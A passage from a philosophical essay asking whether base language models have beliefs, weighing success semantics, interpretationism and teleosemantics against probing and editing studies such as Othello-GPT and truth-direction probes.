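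A base model may not answer the question, so most of its probability may go to neither answer. If A is 0.36 and D is 0.09, the calculation leaves out the remaining 0.55, and the strength of belief is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.09) = 0.8.

The formula is meant for models that have beliefs, and it works only if a "yes" expresses a belief. This is why Hofweber and colleagues exclude models that can lie. But the formula can also fail for a base model that isn't lying. If an interview with a man who gets every capital wrong ends with the question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", a good predictor will give "no" a high probability. We can infer the model's own belief from its answer only if we assume that it is trying to answer truthfully, or that something else connects its "yes" to the truth.

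### Interpretationism and quasi-belief

Having beliefs may take less machinery than we have been requiring. Dennett's view, which Frankish adopted, is a form of interpretationism, as is Donald Davidson's. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if supposing so explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that the system needn't be conscious or intelligent, and that very simple creatures might qualify.

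Lederman and Mahowald apply the view to a puzzle about names. A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare because somebody who meant Shakespeare wrote the original. They argue that a machine can give even new sentences a meaning in this second-hand way. For example, a program that swaps names might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. But language models can invent a new name for something they have just made up, and such a name can't inherit its reference from the training text. If the model had beliefs, desires and intentions, we could easily explain the reference by saying that the model intended the name to refer to its invention.

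Such an explanation uses desires and intentions as well as beliefs, and it is hard to see how it could work with beliefs alone. Supposing that a model believes Canberra is the capital doesn't by itself predict any output. If the model also wants to state the truth, we should expect "Canberra", and if it wants to mislead, perhaps "Sydney". So interpretationism still requires us to attribute desires, though it makes them much easier to attribute. We wouldn't need to find a state that reinforcement strengthens or that fulfilment removes, as Whyte would. A pattern of behaviour that looked like an effort to produce plausible continuations of documents might be enough. But the beliefs that go with that desire are about documents, so Frankish's difficulty about the chat game applies here too.

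Explaining a system by its beliefs and desires also has to work better than explaining it as a physical object or an artifact. *AI Wellbeing* notes that Dennett uses this requirement to exclude thermometers. For a base model, the main rival explanation is that training has made it good at predicting text. This accounts for the miser in one document and the saint in the next without attributing a goal to the model.

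David Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the models people talk to are at least quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, but he avoids claiming that they really have beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p, and quasi-desires work the same way. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only to introduce the term "quasi-belief". An engineer can then ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux, which affects what code it will write, without settling whether a model can believe anything.

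The new term doesn't remove the need for a desire either. When Chalmers explains a model's answer, he pairs a quasi-belief that the answer is the most helpful one with a quasi-desire to be helpful. Without some quasi-desire, a base model's output would fit one quasi-belief about Australia as well as another. A quasi-desire is easy to find within a single text, and the seller of the blue van has an obvious one. For Chalmers, though, the quasi-agent in a conversation is a virtual entity tied to that conversation's thread of memory, not the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. The nearest equivalent for a base model is the text it is continuing. The quasi-belief that the gearbox is failing would then belong to whatever exists while the model continues the seller's note, and the base model itself would have no quasi-beliefs before someone gave it a text.

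## Whether a function can replace a desire

Things without desires can still succeed or fail. A heart, for example, succeeds when it pumps blood and fails when it flutters. If a base model's outputs can succeed or fail in a similar way, we could keep most of success semantics and drop the desires. An output would succeed if it did what training shaped the system to do, and a state's content would be the condition under which the outputs it causes succeed.

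### How training gives parts of a network functions

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. However, an effect can explain why something persists without being its function. This is a problem for Larry Wright's 1973 view, which was roughly that anything that persists because of its effects has those effects as its function. Butlin gives a well-known counterexample from Christopher Boorse, in which nobody ever mends a leaking gas hose because the fumes overcome everyone who goes near enough to fix it. The leak persists because it poisons people, but poisoning them is not its function.

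According to Butlin, Nicholas Shea answered by listing the processes that confer functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Each can stabilise a feature, meaning that the feature persists because of its effects, and each helps living things reach the same outcome reliably as circumstances change. Butlin extends this to artificial networks. Training can give parts of a network functions too, because it preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that don't.

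Goldstein and Levinstein similarly claim that the function of a particular arrangement of a language model's weights depends on its role in lowering the loss. They don't think it matters that changes to the weights, unlike mutations, aren't random, and they are probably right. The weights still have their values because of their effect on the loss.

A more serious difficulty is that nearly every useful weight lowers the loss, so we can't work out what a particular part is for from this effect alone. The heart and the lungs both helped our ancestors survive, and we distinguish their functions by how they helped. We would have to do the same for a network. Suppose some part of it lowers the loss on sentences about Australia. Its function might be to produce the word "Canberra" after certain other words, or to keep track of which city is the capital. Both would lower the loss, but they suggest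 different contents.

### Whether success requires a goal

For Butlin, having a function and having a goal are two ways of being subject to a standard. A glacier has neither, so nothing it does counts as a mistake. Parts or traits, such as hearts, have functions because selection or learning has stabilised them. Goals belong to whole systems and arise only from learning that takes account of how outputs affect later inputs, which Butlin also requires for agency. A heart therefore has a function but no goal, and on this account the same is true of the parts of a base model.

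The belief principle needs something to determine which outputs succeed, and a function can do that without being a goal in Butlin's sense. But desires can also vary while a belief stays the same. The traveller's belief about Australia's capital had a definite content only because it combined with two different desires, and a single function provides no such variety. In the case of the pupil, some state of the nervous system makes it narrow, and narrowing serves its function if the light is bright. By the revised principle, this state has the content that the light is bright, though hardly anyone would call it a belief.

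A base model's outputs vary more than a pupil's because it predicts text by different writers. The same information about Australia might lead it to predict "Canberra" in an encyclopedia and some other city in a letter from a man who gets every capital wrong. Both predictions are good if Canberra is the capital and the model's information about the writers is accurate. So information about writers could partly replace changing desires like the traveller's, by explaining why the same information about Australia leads to different predictions. The function of predicting text could then set the standard of success, which information about writers can't do because it can itself be right or wrong.

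### Nanay's version applied to a base model

Nanay restricts success semantics to the state that immediately triggers and guides an action, which he calls a "pragmatic representation". Someone reaching for an apple has to represent its position, size and weight. If she represents them correctly, she is more likely to grasp it, though she could still fail if, for example, the apple exploded in her hand. Nanay doesn't need to say why she wants the apple, because grasping has its own standard of success.

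He argues that these states are not beliefs. Suppose someone puts on goggles that shift everything to the left, and practises throwing a basketball until she can hit the basket. When she takes the goggles off, she misses again and has to relearn the throw. Her beliefs about where the basket is stay the same while she relearns it, but whatever guides her arm changes.

In a base model, the nearest thing to a state that directly guides action is probably the final list of numbers from which the network calculates its probabilities. If these numbers favour "Canberra", the output succeeds if "Canberra" comes next. Their content is then about the next token, whether or not Canberra is Australia's capital. Nanay accepts a similar result for people. When Judy wants to slap Archibald Leach, who is also Cary Grant, the state that guides her hand represents where his face is but not who he is, because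 the movement is the same under either name. Similarly, the numbers that produce "Canberra" would be the same whether the city was the capital or the writer only thought so.

Nanay's version therefore gives a base model content without desires, but the content is only about words, and the states that have it are not beliefs. (Nanay also leaves out mental actions, and a network's output is not a bodily movement either, so he might not accept even this much.)

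### Papineau's version applied to a base model

Papineau uses functions but also keeps desires, because he thinks the purpose of beliefs is to help satisfy desires. He has a good reason not to derive a belief's content directly from its purpose. Natural selection may have disposed people to believe that they won't be hurt in an unavoidable fight, so that they don't flinch. The belief serves this purpose whether or not they get hurt, so if its purpose directly determined its content, the belief could be true even when the person was about to be wounded.

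Papineau calls this a "special" purpose and contrasts it with the "normal" purpose of satisfying desires. His example is Cuthbert Coward, who would rather remain unscratched than win the battle. If someone persuades Cuthbert that he is safe, he may fight, but he gets what he wants only if he really is safe. The belief's normal purpose still requires it to be true.

This doesn't work for a base model without desires, because satisfying desires can't be the normal purpose of its states. Training kept those states because they lowered the loss, and some may lower it by being wrong about the world. For example, a rule that every country's largest city is its capital would predict a lot of careless writing. We can't dismiss the rule's usefulness as a special purpose unless its normal purpose is something else. We could make correct prediction the normal purpose, but the rule serves that purpose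 whenever the writer is careless, so its content would be about the text, something like "this text will name the largest city".

Papineau contrasts people with imaginary "super-rational" beings whose only aim is to pass on as many genes as possible. People also desire things like warmth and chocolate, so they can succeed or fail in ways that have nothing to do with reproduction, as when a belief about where the chocolate is helps someone get it. A base model's states can succeed or fail only at helping to predict text, so any content they have about chocolate would have to come from their usefulness in predicting text about chocolate.

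### Representing the world as a means to predicting text

Under a function-based theory, a model's states could still have content about the world if the model predicts text by representing the world. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people track the truth, at least about some things, as a by-product. Goldstein and Levinstein give a similar reply to the objection that language models are trained only to predict the next word.

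A small example shows why prediction might require this. Suppose a text consists of letters printed by one of two hidden machines, each equally likely to be the one in use. The left machine prints A 80% of the time and B otherwise, while the right machine prints A only 20% of the time. After a single A, the probability that the left machine is in use is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

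and the probability that the next letter is A is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A good way to predict the text is to estimate which machine is printing it, even though the text never mentions a machine. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2024 study in which Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences from more complicated hidden processes. The networks' internal numbers encoded the probability of each hidden state, including information about tokens after the next one.

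This shows that a network trained only on prediction can learn about what produced its data. But the estimate of 0.8 is also a summary of the letters so far, and the network uses it only to predict more letters. Someone who thinks the content is about text could accept the result and say the network has found an efficient way to describe text.

### A network that tracks a game board

The same dispute arises over a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the player then turns the trapped discs over. A move can therefore change squares that don't appear in the list of moves. If Black opens with F5, for example, the disc on E5 turns black.

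Goldstein and Levinstein describe how Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3 C4", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to give legal moves a high probability, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised. The researchers then trained probes to tell from the network's internal activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes had an error rate of 1.7%.

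A probe might compute the board from a record of the moves, even if the network never used such a board. So the researchers also edited the network's internal numbers to change what was on a square, and checked whether its predictions changed to match. For example, after the five moves listed above, White can play F4 only because there is a white disc on D6. If an edit turned that disc black, a network that relied on the board should give F4 a much lower probability. Edits of this general kind changed the predictions as expected, even for boards that no legal game could produce. This is strong evidence that the network used the information the probes had found.

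Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that some of the network's success came from separate rules for choosing moves. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may make its behaviour less like that of a mind. But a rule such as "if D6 is white and E5 is black, White can play F4" still depends on the board, so using such rules is compatible with having content about the board.

Vafa and colleagues, also in 2024, proposed stricter tests for models of this kind, inspired by a theorem about when two sequences leave a rule-governed system in the same state. In Othello, for example, the move sequences "F5 D6 C3 D3 C4" and "F5 D6 C4 D3 C3" lead to the same board, so a network that tracks the board should allow the same next moves after both. They applied their tests to navigation, logic puzzles and Othello, and found that language models that did well on existing tests differed in how coherent their internal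 models were. Their results for city maps were negative, which suggests that a network can predict well with a rather poor map.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise a different worry, that researchers may find only the concepts they look for. Probes of Othello networks give very different results depending on whether researchers classify the board by colour or by whose turn it is. A function-based theory can't easily choose between these descriptions. "D6 is white" and "D6 belongs to the player about to move" are equivalent for anyone who knows it is White's turn, and either would explain the network's success.

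### How to decide between moves and the board

In these experiments, the list of moves completely determines the board. A state that is accurate about the board is also accurate about what the list implies, so no ordinary game can show which of the two the state represents. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the rules of Othello to a language that makes some moves grammatical and others not. The experiments therefore support the claim that the network tracks more than a string of moves, but they can't show that the network's state is about a board rather than the structure of the list.

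Transcripts with mistakes in them could help show whether a network represents the board the players used or only the board the transcript implies. Suppose researchers train a network on transcripts of real games in which the note-taker occasionally writes down the wrong square. The players carry on from the real board, so some of their later moves will look illegal on the board the transcript implies. A network that represents only the implied board should keep working from it, whereas one that represents the players' board should use the illegal-looking moves as evidence of a mistake, revise the earlier squares, and predict the rest of the game better.

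The revised state might still represent only the board that best fits the whole text, rather than the players' board. These differ when the text never reveals a mistake, because the state then fits the text but not the players' board. A function-based theory gives a reason to think the state represents the players' board. Papineau observes that a plastic ice cream can cause the belief that there is an ice cream in front of you, but that the belief is about real ice creams, because they explain why we have the ability to form it. Similarly, if training kept the network's ability to track boards because its boards usually matched the players', then a board that doesn't match is an error, even if nothing in the text reveals it.

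Ordinary text resembles the faulty transcripts more than the perfect ones. People make mistakes and tell lies about Australia, but the country itself affects what many writers say. If a network used this common source to predict all of them, there would be good reason to say that it had content about Australia. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 study in which Gurnee and Tegmark could read the locations of places from the internal numbers of Llama-2, a language model trained on text, in a pattern that closely matched real geography. This shows that the network contains the information. It would take experiments like the edits to Othello-GPT to show that the network's predictions depend on the information, and texts by mistaken writers to show that the information tracks the places and not just what people usually write about them.

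### Criteria for belief that don't mention desire

Even if a state has content about the world, it may not be a belief. The pupil's state had content too. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for when a representation in a language model is enough like a belief, and each can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
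- Coherence: it treats a sentence and its negation as opposites, gives the same verdict on different wordings of the same claim, and extends to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- Uniformity: the model represents truth in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

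None of these mentions a desire. Herrmann and Levinstein say that true beliefs help an agent with desires get what it wants, and that a language model's true beliefs should explain its skilful performance even if it has no desires. This is close to replacing desire with function, although they don't require the skill to come from any particular history.

The criteria are harder to meet than they may look. One published probe distinguished true from false statements with more than 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to 40–60%, depending on the layer and the training method, which showed that it had not been detecting truth. Later work found representations that worked better with negation, but Herrmann and Levinstein describe some evidence that the direction in which a network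 encodes truth differs even between closely related kinds of statements, which counts against uniformity.

Desires matter again when we test for use. In Othello, we know which moves should become illegal when an edit changes a square, but the right change after editing a belief depends on what the system is doing. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, a model trying to tell the truth and one trying to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but they would behave quite differently. For a base model, we could assume that its outputs have the function of predicting text. Changing its belief about Australia's capital should then affect its predictions differently for well-informed writers and for writers who get every capital wrong. This test doesn't require the model to have a desire, but it does require an assumption about what counts as doing well.

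Friedman and Duede argue that we can't use criteria like these to identify beliefs without evidence from behaviour in many different settings. Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and plan the whole trial around it without believing it. What she accepts guides her actions, fits together fairly well and covers many subjects, so someone using a probe might easily mistake it for a belief. But her beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, while what she accepts depends on what is at stake. To tell them apart, we have to change the evidence and the stakes and see what she does.

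This objection matters a good deal for base models. While continuing an essay by someone who thinks the Earth is flat, a network might rely on a representation of a flat Earth for several pages and meet the criterion of use throughout. To find out whether this was like acceptance, researchers could change the writer and see whether that representation disappeared while some other representation of the Earth's shape stayed the same. They couldn't vary the model's stakes, because a base model has nothing to gain or lose, and any stakes they wrote into the text would belong to a character.

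Friedman and Duede propose combining the internal methods with systematic tests of behaviour. This seems right, particularly since many combinations of belief and desire fit the same behaviour. Editing a state and then observing its effects with many different writers uses both kinds of evidence.

### Whether the result is still success semantics

Strictly speaking, the revised theory isn't a form of success semantics, because Whyte and Stalnaker both define belief in terms of the fulfilment of desires. The revised theory keeps only Ramsey's broader idea that a belief's content is the condition under which acting on it is useful, and it explains usefulness by function. That makes it a form of teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain content by function. According to one such theory, a toad's visual state represents small, dark, moving objects because toads that responded to such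 objects were better at catching flies. Papineau's theory is a form of both success semantics and teleosemantics, since it explains desires by their functions and beliefs by their part in satisfying desires.

Replacing desires with functions has a clear advantage for base models, because functions come from training and remain when it ends. A state can therefore keep the same content whether the model is continuing a saint's letter or a miser's, and we don't have to assign the content to a character or wait for someone to attach a booking program. But having such content no longer makes a state a belief. On the original theory, a state is a belief because it can help the agent get whatever it wants. A base model's state about Australia can help predict many kinds of writers, but the only success it contributes to is correct prediction. Anyone who thinks a belief must be able to serve different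 ends will say that the model only represents Australia. Others may call the state a belief because its information is accurate, coherent and widely used, but they will need a reason other than success semantics.
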